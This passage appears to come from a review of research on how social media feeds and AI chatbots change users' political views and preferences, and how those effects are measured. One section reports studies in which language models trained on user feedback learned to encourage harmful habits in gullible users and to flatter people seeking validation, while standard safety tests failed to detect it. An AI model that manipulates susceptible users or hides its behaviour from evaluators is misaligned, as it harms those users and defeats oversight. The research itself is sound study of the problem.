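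A simpler possible explanation for the asymmetry is that people who already used the chronological feed differed from those who used the algorithmic one, since the researchers randomly assigned only the feed people used during the experiment. The chronological users were slightly older, better educated and more active on X. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but people who turn off an algorithm may also differ in ways the survey didn't measure, such as how much they like to be in control. Many of them had probably used the algorithmic feed at some point, since it was the default, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when someone encounters the algorithm for the first time.

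A stronger design would randomly assign new users a feed for each of two consecutive periods. Some would have the algorithmic feed and then the chronological one, others the reverse, and others the same feed throughout. Comparing people who switched from the algorithmic feed with people who only had the chronological one would show how much of the algorithm's effect remained, without relying on anyone's earlier choice of feed.

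### Why the results differ

The null result from Facebook and Instagram is consistent with the positive result from X. Guess and colleagues only switched the algorithm off, and doing that on X had no detectable effect on attitudes either. The effect on X came from switching it on. Long-standing users may already have absorbed most of an algorithm's influence and followed the accounts it promoted, so switching it off would change little. Forecasts for existing users would also miss this earlier influence.

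The experiments also made different changes to feeds. Facebook users who were moved to a chronological feed saw more political content but less incivility, and the effects of these changes could have offset each other. Piccardi and colleagues changed the position of one kind of post, chosen because it was likely to affect hostility, and hostility changed. X's algorithm made conservative posts more common without affecting hostility. A feed can therefore contain material that polarizes people even if switching to another feed doesn't change polarization overall.

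Some attitudes may change too slowly for these studies to detect. Suppose an algorithm would eventually shift party loyalty by 0.5 standard deviations, and each week people move 1% of the remaining distance. After seven weeks the shift would be only 0.03 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance in most experiments. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues change more easily than party identity, which might take much longer than several weeks to shift.

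Behaviour can also change without attitudes changing. People on the chronological Facebook feed spent less time there because it was less engaging, and there is no reason this alone should have changed their politics.

Finally, these experiments change only some people's feeds, but people influence one another, so the measured effect can be smaller than the effect of changing everyone's feed. Suppose an algorithm directly shifts each user's opinion by 0.1, and users also adopt half of the average shift among their friends. If a random half of users get the algorithm, the average shift will be 0.15 in the treatment group and 0.05 in the control group, whose friends include treated users. The experiment will measure the difference, 0.1, but opinions would shift by 0.2 if everyone got the algorithm.

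Allcott and colleagues make a similar point about phone use, since people may spend more time on social media when their friends do. Content producers can respond too. Hohnhold and colleagues warn that randomizing users doesn't capture how advertisers and publishers react to a change. If X promoted activists to all its users, more people might become activists on X, and an experiment on a few thousand readers would miss the effect of the new activists' posts.

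## What have randomized experiments on conversations with AI found?

Unlike a feed, a chatbot mostly responds to whatever its users bring up. Researchers can let users choose the topics or assign them a conversation, and the two approaches can give very different results. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) used both in one experiment with 3,160 participants. For eight weeks, one group had a custom-built chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups had an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

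Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and one overt conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a two-option question about the policy, the covert effect was 1 percentage point and the overt effect was 21. If the three groups were about the same size, the difference between any two would have a standard error of about 0.04 standard deviations, or somewhat less after adjusting for people's earlier views. The covert effect is therefore hard to distinguish from zero, but the experiment was large enough to rule out a covert effect close to 0.36.

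Kalla concludes that survey experiments, which assign people to persuasive conversations, probably overstate the risk to democracy because chatbots can't force their users into such conversations. The reasoning depends on a simple identity:

average shift = share of users exposed × average shift among those exposed

The experiment measures the average shift when everyone has a persuasive conversation. If only 5% of users would choose to have one, and they responded like the participants, the average shift across all users would be 0.018 instead of 0.36.

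The same identity limits what we can learn from the covert result. If the policy came up for only a tenth of users, the covert arguments shifted those users by an average of 0.34, almost as much as the overt conversation did. If it came up for everyone, the arguments were very weak. In both cases, a company running this chatbot would shift its users by 0.034 on average, but in the first case it could have a much larger effect by making the chatbot raise the topic.

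Besides its openness, the overt conversation differed from the covert ones in being entirely about the policy and coming at the end of the experiment. Other studies have varied disclosure separately, with mixed results. *Just the Facts* (2026), which tested conversations about conspiracy theories, found that telling people the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect, though the data are compatible with a difference of up to six points on a 100-point scale. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing persuasive intent reduced persuasion. Neither result suggests that secrecy made the covert chatbot less persuasive.

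Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further than Kalla and argues that the persuasive power AI shows in studies hasn't carried over to the real world. But a lack of visible effects is weak evidence, because influence is hard to detect without a comparison group. Kalla's experiment had one, so it supports the argument better. It still concerns one policy and a chatbot that people chose to use. It says less about AI accounts that join online discussions uninvited, as in the discontinued Reddit experiment that Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analyse in *How Far Did They Go?*

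### Assigned conversations

A persuasive conversation with an AI can have a large immediate effect on people's views. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the main experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, so the results exclude any effect of simply talking to a chatbot.

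| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the control chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly selected members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI therefore shifted people about 13 points more than a neutral chat did, but less than 5 points more than an elite debater did. A regulator deciding whether to allow AI campaigning might care about the smaller number if human campaigners would otherwise reach the same people, and the larger one if nobody would.

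Much of the AI's lead came from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to a similar length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. In *Just the Facts*, roughly halving the AI's output, from 1,226 words per conversation to 588, made no detectable difference. Hackenburg and colleagues made a much bigger cut, from roughly 1,900 words to about 330. The results may differ because extra information matters less once people have received a lot of it, though opinions on policy and belief in conspiracy theories may also respond differently.

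*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025) found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a single AI-written message, a difference of 2.94 points. These figures imply an effect of about 10 points for the conversation and 7 for the message, so most of the conversation's effect didn't require interaction.

A companion study in *Nature* randomly assigned voters in the United States, Canada and Poland to a chatbot that promoted one side or the other in their country's election (AIhub, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*, 2026). According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Harris, and a pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters just over two points towards Trump. In Canada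 and Poland, opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points. David Rand, a senior author of both papers, says in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) that about one in ten respondents in those two countries changed how they said they would vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States. He cautions that people may not vote the way they say they will.

Some studies measure actions. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. Google DeepMind's study of harmful manipulation, with 10,101 participants, also measured behaviour. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Both can change what people do, so an estimate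 of the induced shift can't show which one occurred.

### How long the effects last

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained one month after the conversations with GPT-4o. Rand gave the news agency AFP slightly different figures of about half in Britain and a third in the United States. If a third remained among American Trump supporters, their shift of almost four points would have shrunk to just over one.

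These figures imply a decay rate if we assume that an effect loses the same proportion of its size every month:

share left after t months = q^t

where q is the share left after one month. The paper's figures for Britain imply a loss of 58% to 64% a month, so the effect halves roughly every three weeks. The American figure implies a loss of 67% a month. The A/B user's fading rule happens to have a similar rate, since losing a fifth of a lean each week leaves 41% after four weeks.

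A single follow-up can't test the assumption of constant decay. Suppose a conversation moves people by 10 points and 4 points remain after a month. At least three patterns fit:

| Pattern | After one month | After two months | After six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same proportion fades every month | 4.0 | 1.6 | 0.04 |
| Fading slows over time, with 10 / (1 + 1.5t) points left | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
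| Six points fade within weeks and four never do | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The forecasts for six months differ by a factor of 100. The average shift could fade more slowly over time even if each person's shift decays at a constant rate, because the shifts that fade quickly soon contribute little to the average. A second follow-up would help distinguish these patterns if enough people responded.

The gap between the groups can also close without anyone changing back. If people in the control group hear the same arguments on the news a few weeks later, they may catch up with those who heard them from the AI. The measured decay would then depend on how often the arguments appear elsewhere, so it would be a mistake to use the decay rate from a widely covered topic in a transition model for an obscure one.

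Fading could explain part of the gap in Kalla's experiment, since some of the covert arguments came weeks before the end. If 40% of an effect remains after a month and the effect decays at a constant rate, conversations spread evenly over eight weeks would have kept about half of their total effect by the end. Fading would then account for a factor of about two, but the overt conversation was about ten times as effective.

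### Changes in beliefs and in how people act on them

Much of the persuasion in these experiments may have changed people's beliefs rather than what they want, as when the language learner discovers that her lessons work. *Just the Facts* found a clear difference from the standard conversation only when researchers told the AI not to use evidence or reasoned counterarguments. PsyPost reports that removing facts and evidence more than halved the chatbots' persuasive power in the international election experiments. Claims needn't be true to persuade people. Most of the chatbots' claims in the election studies were accurate, but chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

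Facts could also change what people want, so these results don't prove that preferences stayed the same. Researchers could investigate this by asking people about their aims as well as the policy. If someone turned against a tariff and changed her estimate of its effect on jobs, but still ranked jobs as highly as before, a change in belief would explain her shift better than a change in preference.

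People can also become less sure of a view without giving it up. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes experiments in which an AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's stated views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could increase it. But in the American election experiment, talking to a chatbot that supported a voter's own candidate strengthened the voter's initial attitude. The studies measured different things, and someone could rate a candidate more highly without becoming more confident in that judgment.

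*What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) shows another way that AI advice can change behaviour. Gorodnichenko and Heil surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026 and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group received information about past inflation, another spent up to five minutes discussing inflation and its implications for their finances with an AI, a third did both, and a control group did neither. This design lets them estimate how expectations affect spending separately for people with and without AI advice.

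In its simplest form, the relationship is

planned spending = a + b × expected inflation

Information about inflation changes what people expect, whereas the conversation changed b, the extent to which they act on their expectations. Suppose people normally plan to spend 1% more for every extra point of inflation they expect, because they want to buy before prices rise. If an AI advises them to cut back, they might plan to spend 1% less instead. Gorodnichenko and Heil found that the AI generally recommended cutting back, and that the conversation did little to change people's uncertainty or their understanding of economics.

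Advice that helps people work out how to get what they already want can change their choices without changing u. This is a problem for methods that assume a fixed choice model.

### What is different about conversation data

Conversations contain information that clicks don't. The language learner's lessons could be explained by her enjoying them or by her wanting to speak Italian. She might tell a chatbot that she has booked a holiday in Rome, which would suggest the second explanation. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), participants chose a political issue that mattered to them and described their position in their own words. They could correct a summary of this position, and they rated their agreement with it before and after the conversation. This measured change in a view that each person actually held, rather than in everyone's view of the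 same policy.

But people may not act for the reasons they give. They may also repeat the chatbot's wording without agreeing with it, so a user who starts to describe her goals in new terms may still have the same goals.

Letting users choose the topic creates the same confounding as letting them choose what to watch, since someone who asks a chatbot for vegetarian recipes has probably already thought about eating less meat. It also limits what logs can be used to study, because they contain little about topics users rarely raise. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which 28.8% of use was for practical guidance and 23.9% for writing, while only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection.

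The chatbot also adapts to each reply, so two people in the same experimental group don't receive the same treatment. Suppose half of the participants are sceptical. They keep asking for evidence, receive 20 factual claims each and move 5 points towards the AI's position. The others receive 10 claims each and move 15 points. Comparing the two kinds of conversation would suggest that facts make an AI less persuasive, even if every additional fact helped. Random assignment ensures a fair comparison between the instructions given to the AI, but not between the messages that people happen to receive. To measure how facts affect persuasion, researchers have to randomize the instruction to use them, as *Just the Facts* did.

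Chatbots with memory can adapt to earlier conversations too. *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026), on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, describes a test with 167 users in five American states. Each user's own ChatGPT account received the same election questions twice with memory on and twice with it off. Repeating the questions let the researchers separate the effect of memory from normal variation between answers. Memory changed the answers by 0.16 standard deviations more than chance variation did. With memory on, the answers also leaned slightly towards the user's party (by 0.08, which could be due to chance). The test measured what ChatGPT tells people, not how they respond.

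CITP Blog also found that ChatGPT's behaviour had changed since an earlier test. When people gave their priorities and asked whom to vote for, it named a better match in 2 of 576 answers before the election and in 34 of 616 about a week after it. The share of these answers that cited an official source of voting information fell from 78% to zero. If a company changes its chatbot like this partway through a long experiment, the comparison between randomized groups remains fair, but the baseline is a mixture of two systems.

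Anthropic's 2026 analysis of about 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, is large enough to reveal patterns that occur only once in many thousands of conversations. But it has no comparison group, so it counts these patterns without estimating how much the chatbot changed users' preferences. Suppose that in 1,500 of the conversations, or one in 1,000, a user adopts a view that the chatbot suggested. If 90% of those users would have reached the same view through a search engine or a friend, the chatbot made a difference in 150 conversations. The true figure could be anywhere from zero to 1,500, and analysing more conversations wouldn't narrow the range.

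Even if a user says that the chatbot changed her mind, the text of the conversation can't show what she would have thought otherwise, because she doesn't know. The chatbot may also have influenced people whose conversations show no sign of it. A company could estimate the effect of the chatbot offering its own views by randomly giving some users a version that avoids doing so, then surveying both groups later. Counting patterns in conversations would still help the company decide which ones to investigate.

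### Taking the chatbot away

Zhao and colleagues instead compared people with and without AI. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Software blocked more than 30 assistants. The control group gave up AI for a day to make the two groups' experiences more alike, and so reduce differences in who dropped out and in how much people guessed what the researchers wanted to hear.

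People who gave up AI for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the control group and interacted with more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI. Giving up AI had no significant effect on their emotional state or general well-being. Since 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, the result suggests that a chatbot can affect people's social lives without acting as a companion.

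The study is better evidence of how people respond to losing access to AI than of how their preferences change. People may have talked to colleagues more because they needed help, not because they had come to want more company. Their behavior after regaining access is more relevant to their preferences. Two weeks later, the treatment group reported spending less time on AI than the control group, by 0.43 standard deviations. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not differ significantly in messages or time. The results may differ because the people who shared records were unusual, or because participants reported using AI less when they thought the researchers expected it. The study is therefore weak evidence of a lasting change in how much people wanted to use AI.

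The reduction in loneliness did last. It was 0.16 standard deviations in the follow-up, and the apparent growth from 0.10 could easily be due to chance. However, 76% of the treatment group answered the follow-up survey, compared with 66% of the control group. If lonely people in the treatment group were especially likely to stop responding, or lonely people in the control group especially likely to continue, the follow-up would exaggerate the benefit.

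A withdrawal experiment can study people who have used a system for years, whereas an experiment that introduces a chatbot needs people who are new to it. But removing a system doesn't necessarily reverse the effect of adding it, as the experiments with X's algorithm showed. For example, someone who stopped asking colleagues for help when she started using ChatGPT may find, after two weeks without it, that her colleagues have also got used to asking ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues also recruited only people who would accept $40 a week to give up AI, which probably excluded many of those who depended on it most.

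## How much do people differ in how easily they are influenced?

Kalla's covert chatbot had little effect on average, perhaps because the policy rarely came up. But people may also respond differently to the same conversation or feed. If a new feed raises users' average lean towards topic A by 0.02, it may have moved everyone by 0.02, which hardly matters, or it may have moved 2% of users by 1.0 and the rest not at all. With β = 1, someone in that 2% who started out indifferent would now pick A 73% of the time. On a platform with ten million users, that 2% would be 200,000 people.

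### What a two-group experiment can reveal

A randomized experiment can't show any one person's induced shift, because nobody is in both groups. Suppose that afterwards 52% of users with the new feed prefer A, compared with 50% of users with the old one. The new feed may have switched 2% of users to A and affected nobody else, or it may have switched 50% to A and 48% away from it. A larger experiment would measure the 52% and the 50% more precisely, but the share of people affected could still be anything from 2% to 98%.

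If the researcher assumes that the feed turned nobody against A, the answer is exactly 2%. The assumption is reasonable if people follow the mere-exposure rule and the new feed just shows more of A. It would be wrong under biased assimilation, because people who dislike A would turn further against it.

A difference in the spread of scores between the two groups shows that people responded differently. If everyone moves by 0.02, the spread is the same in both groups. If 2% of users move by 1.0 instead, and they start from the same range of positions as everyone else, the variance rises from, say, 1 to 1.02. Detecting this rise takes about twice as many users as detecting the average shift of 0.02. Equal spreads don't show that people responded alike, though. If the susceptible users started about half a standard deviation below average, their rise would leave the variance unchanged.

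### Comparing groups of users

A researcher who can guess which users are susceptible can estimate the effect on them separately. Suppose the susceptible users are all among the 10% of users who are most active late at night. The average effect in that group would then be 0.2, ten times the overall average. The estimate would be only about three times as noisy, because the group is a tenth of the size, so the effect would be easier to detect there than in the whole population.

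But she has to guess the right trait, and testing many traits produces false discoveries. If none of 14 traits matters and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 51%. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 14 traits of the people in their persuasion experiments, corrected for the number of tests, and found that two traits affected the AI's lead over human persuaders. The lead was 8.7 points among people who initially agreed less with the policy and 3.7 among those who agreed more, though people who already agree have less room to move. It was also larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points compared with 5.4).

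These differences are in the AI's lead, not its total effect. They are also averages, so a few very susceptible people spread across all the groups would not stand out.

### Estimating the effect on each person

Estimates for individuals are usually noisy, and the largest ones tend to be large partly by luck. A hierarchical model corrects for this by pulling each estimate towards the group average, which statisticians call shrinkage:

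shrunken estimate = average + w × (raw estimate − average)

where w is the reliability of the raw estimates (the variance of the true effects as a share of the total).

Suppose the average effect is 0.1, the true effects have a variance of 0.04 and the errors have a variance of 0.16. Then w is 0.2, and a user with a raw estimate of 1.1 gets a shrunken estimate of 0.3. With 16 times as much data about her, the error variance would be 0.01, w would be 0.8, and the same raw estimate would shrink only to 0.9.

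The formula works well if true effects follow a bell curve, but it can hide a small susceptible group. Suppose that 2% of users have an effect of 1.0, the rest have none, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2. The formula would shrink a susceptible user's raw estimate of 1.0 to 0.34. A model with two types of user would keep the estimate at almost exactly 1.0, because an unaffected user would hardly ever produce one that high.

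Hackenburg and colleagues checked for this problem when they compared persuaders, most of whom had held several conversations. After shrinkage, the highest of the 318 estimates for human persuaders was 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI's. Shrinkage could have hidden an exceptionally persuasive human, so the researchers repeated the analysis without it. Only three estimates were then significantly above the AI's, fewer than the about 16 expected by chance. This analysis measures differences among persuaders, not among the people they tried to persuade.

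A platform could measure one user's susceptibility directly by flipping a coin each week to decide whether she gets the new feed or the old one. If her weekly score fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.5, then after 20 weeks of each feed, the estimate of the new feed's effect on her would have a standard error of about 0.16. That is precise enough to distinguish an effect of 1.0 from one of 0.02.

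This only works if the effects wear off. Suppose a month of the new feed adds 1.0 to her lean, and 40% of any effect remains a month later. If the platform alternated the feeds every month, her months with the old feed would include some of the new feed's influence, and the measured difference would settle at 0.71 instead of 1.0. Choosing the feed at random each month removes this bias if the effects of different months add together. But if the first month changed her mind for good, all the later months would look the same whichever feed she saw.

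Effects on political attitudes can last too long for such a trial. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 14% of the original. If it had faded at the constant monthly rate implied by *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, only about 1% would have remained after five months. The two studies aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that fading slows down or that some people keep much more of the effect than others. Everyone could have kept about a seventh of the shift, or one person in seven could have kept all of it. A researcher could reduce the carry-over by using a new topic for each conversation, and would then be measuring how persuadable someone is in general.

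### Do different people need different messages?

Different groups often respond similarly to political persuasion. Alexander Coppock's book *Persuasion in Parallel* argues that information moves people from different parties and backgrounds in the same direction and by similar amounts. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) cites a body of research with the same conclusion. These findings are good evidence against the idea that messages usually persuade one party and repel the other, but weaker evidence that individuals are alike. If only 2% of people were susceptible and they were spread evenly across the parties, the parties would still shift in parallel.

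Microtargeting, which means tailoring messages to people's traits, helps only if different people respond best to different messages. Suppose one message moves half the population by 6 points and the other half by 2, and a second message does the reverse. Either message alone would move people by 4 points on average, while giving each person the message that works better on them would move everyone by 6. But if some people move by 10 points and others by 2 whichever message they see, tailoring adds nothing, even though people differ greatly in how easily they are influenced. A campaign could still exploit that difference by contacting the people who are easiest to influence.

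Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write messages using up to nine facts about each participant. They compared these messages with a generic one and with messages tailored to the wrong traits. The table shows each type's effect in percentage points, relative to a control group.

| Issue | Correctly tailored | Generic | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
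| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

On average, correctly tailored messages did not perform significantly differently from the generic message, and on two issues they did significantly worse. Using more facts didn't noticeably help either. But GPT-4's tailoring may not have matched what different groups find convincing, so the experiment doesn't prove that everyone responds best to the same message.

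Larger experiments have found either a small benefit from personalization or no evidence of one. Across the 76,977 participants in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, personalization increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and no version of it added more than 1 point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found no evidence that tailoring or conversation was more persuasive than a single generic message.

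Other studies are more favourable to microtargeting. According to Hackenburg and Margetts, an earlier study by Ben Tappin and colleagues found a significant advantage on some issues. MIT News reports that in the same study, targeting people by one trait worked as well as targeting them by several. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found a small but consistent benefit from matching ads to personality in four studies. In a simulation based on the results, matching led an extra 2,490 people out of every 100,000 to rate an ad above the midpoint of a persuasiveness scale. The simulation counted them as persuaded, but people may find an ad persuasive without changing their views.

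In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), which measured donations, personalized appeals raised more than generic ones in the second study but not in the first. Appeals personalized to the wrong traits raised less than generic ones in both. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that such results may conflict because researchers personalize in different ways, some using demographic facts and others people's existing views. The evidence suggests that tailoring a political message usually makes it only slightly more persuasive, but it doesn't show how much people differ in how easily they are influenced in general.

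### Models that learn which users to target

A chatbot can learn during training to treat susceptible users differently, even if nobody estimates who they are. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on approval and disapproval from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a problem such as gambling or drug use. "Gameable" users approved when it encouraged the habit, while the others approved of sound advice. Each user had a short profile, and the profiles of gameable users hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

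The incentive follows from a simple inequality. If p is the probability that a user is gameable, encouraging the habit increases expected approval when

p × gain from a gameable user > (1 − p) × loss from any other user

If the gain from encouraging a gameable user's habit equals the loss from encouraging anyone else's, a model does better by encouraging the habit only when the probability that the user is gameable exceeds 50%. If only 2% of users were gameable, a model that couldn't distinguish between users would therefore do best by giving everyone good advice. But if something in a user's profile raises that probability to 90%, the model does better by encouraging her habit.

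The model can learn to target gameable users from clues unrelated to gullibility. In further tests with equal numbers of gameable and other users, it learned to use a user's favourite colour when that was the only difference between the profiles. When the starting information was identical, the model had to rely on the conversation itself. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

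Tests based on averages can miss this behaviour. If a model harms 2% of users and nobody else, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no harmful ones. Standard tests are even less likely to detect it, because their questions may contain none of the clues that trigger it, and adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't help. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original on tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Mixing safety examples into training raised models' scores on such tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. A better test would present the same problem from users with different traits, taken from the kinds of conversations used in training, and report results for each group.

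Williams and colleagues describe the behaviour as exploiting flaws in users' feedback rather than changing their preferences. They also chose how the simulated users would respond, so the study doesn't show what share of real people are gameable. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) warns that tests in which one AI tries to persuade another may exaggerate how susceptible people are. But companies do have this kind of user feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on the heart emojis that users give to a chatbot's replies. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in commercial use, found that models predicting users' approval were unsuitable for training chatbots directly, partly because people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common.

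A model that can't tell which users want flattery may learn to flatter other users too. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, using the Reddit community's verdict on whether the poster was at fault. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of these users in training made the model 3 to 4 points more likely to tell at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong. Explicitly asking for honesty made little difference. The rate rose by 11 points for posters who did so and by 13 points for those who made no request.

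When users' goals were visible during training, the model mostly targeted validation-seekers, reassuring at least 96% of them whether or not they were at fault. It became stricter with at-fault posters who had other goals. The inequality suggests why hiding the goals can affect everyone. If undeserved reassurance bothers other users only a tenth as much as it pleases validation-seekers, p has to exceed only 9% for the total gain to outweigh the total loss. In the standard version of the training, about 25% of users were validation-seekers.

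Comparing subgroups after such training could be misleading, because a minority's preferences would have made the model too lenient with everyone. Standard sycophancy tests also did not detect the change. The main model's scores on them stayed within about 4 points of the original model's, while its reassurance of at-fault posters rose by 6 to 25 points. This study also used simulated users, so it doesn't show how strong the effect of real users' reactions would be.

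### Protection or exploitation

A company that knew which users were most easily influenced could use that information to protect them, for example by keeping gambling videos out of their feeds, or to sell them gambling. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) acknowledges that detailed profiles could help a system manipulate people, but argues that safeguards and user control can manage this risk. It adds that systems designed around majority preferences also influence people.

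Exploiting susceptible people may require less accurate estimates than protecting them. Suppose a test identifies 90% of the susceptible 2% but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Only about 27% of the people it flags would be susceptible. A company that restricted what all the flagged people could see would inconvenience many of them for no benefit, whereas a fraudster would lose almost nothing by messaging them all.

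General warnings don't require anyone to identify susceptible people, but they may not protect people enough. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested pop-up warnings on ads tailored to people's personalities, and the tailored ads kept a persuasive advantage. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports more encouraging results from warning people before they talk to a persuasive AI.

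A ban on storing susceptibility scores wouldn't prevent exploitation either. Williams and colleagues trained models that had no such scores but could still tell users apart by a favourite colour alone.

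## Can long-run effects on users be estimated without deploying a new system?

A company could run a six-month experiment to learn how a new feed would change its users over that time, but it may not want to wait that long or expose people to a feed that might harm them. Off-policy evaluation instead uses logs from the old recommendation policy to estimate how the new one would perform. For a single recommendation, this can mean weighting each record by how likely the new policy would be to show the same item. Long-run effects depend on whole sequences of recommendations, which are much harder to weight.

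### Weighting whole histories

The weight for a user's history multiplies the ratios for all T steps:

weight = [new(a₁) / old(a₁)] × [new(a₂) / old(a₂)] × … × [new(a_T) / old(a_T)]

Here a₁ is what the old policy showed at the first step, and new(a₁) and old(a₁) are the probabilities that the new and old policies would show it, given the history so far. If the log contains the true probabilities and there is overlap, the weighted average of users' outcomes is correct on average, even if the researcher doesn't know how preferences change.

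Suppose the old policy shows A or B with probability 0.5 each, and the new one shows A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Each A multiplies the weight by 1.8 and each B multiplies it by 0.2. The average weight is always 1, but the average squared weight is (1.8² + 0.2²) / 2 = 1.64 after one step and 1.64^T after T steps. N logged users therefore provide roughly as much information as N / 1.64^T users in a direct test of the new policy.

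| Steps | Average squared weight | What 100,000 logged users are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 61,000 users |
| 10 | 141 | 710 users |
| 30 | 2.8 million | less than a tenth of one user |

After ten steps, 35% of people using the new policy would have seen only A. Only about 98 of the 100,000 logged users saw only A, so each counts as 357 people. After 30 steps, 65% of people using the new policy would have seen A at least 27 times, but the log has only about a one in three chance of containing even one such user.

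Capping the weights makes the estimate less noisy but biases it. With a cap of 50, the users who saw only A for ten steps would contribute 5% of the total instead of 35%. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026), which evaluates a recommender over single sessions, found that its weighted estimate differed from the actual average result. It attributes the difference to capped weights and an imperfect estimate of the old policy's probabilities.

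If old recommendations eventually stop affecting a user, a researcher can ignore them. Hu and Wager (2021), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes under Sequential Ignorability*, multiply the ratios for only the most recent steps. Under the A/B user's fading rule, 11% of an effect remains after ten weeks, so weighting by the last ten steps would introduce only a modest error and keep the average squared weight at 141. The method relies on the assumption that effects fade to make up for the missing data, so it would work badly if a few weeks of a feed permanently changed someone's preferences.

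### Other ways to reduce the noise

Friday's recommendation can't affect Monday's clicks, so per-step weighting multiplies Monday's clicks only by the ratios up to Monday. This makes an estimate of total clicks less noisy, but it doesn't help estimate what users want at the end, because every earlier step could have affected that.

A doubly robust estimate starts with a fitted model's prediction and uses weights only to correct the model's errors:

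estimate = predicted outcome under the new policy + average of [weight × (actual outcome − predicted outcome)]

This estimate is correct on average if either the weights or the model is right. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates this with 1,000 simulated one-step decisions whose effects varied between people. A model that left out this variation had a bias of 0.072, which the correction reduced to 0.002. When the model was already right, the correction made the estimate slightly noisier. Over many steps, the correction still multiplies weights, so it can be very noisy unless the model's errors are small.

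*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) avoids the long product by weighting records according to how often people are in each state under the two policies. Suppose 20% of users strongly prefer A in a typical week under the old policy, and 50% would under the new one. Records from users in that state then get a weight of 2.5, multiplied by the ratio for the current recommendation, whether the policy has been running for ten weeks or a hundred. The researcher can estimate the 50% from the old logs, which show how people move between states after each recommendation.

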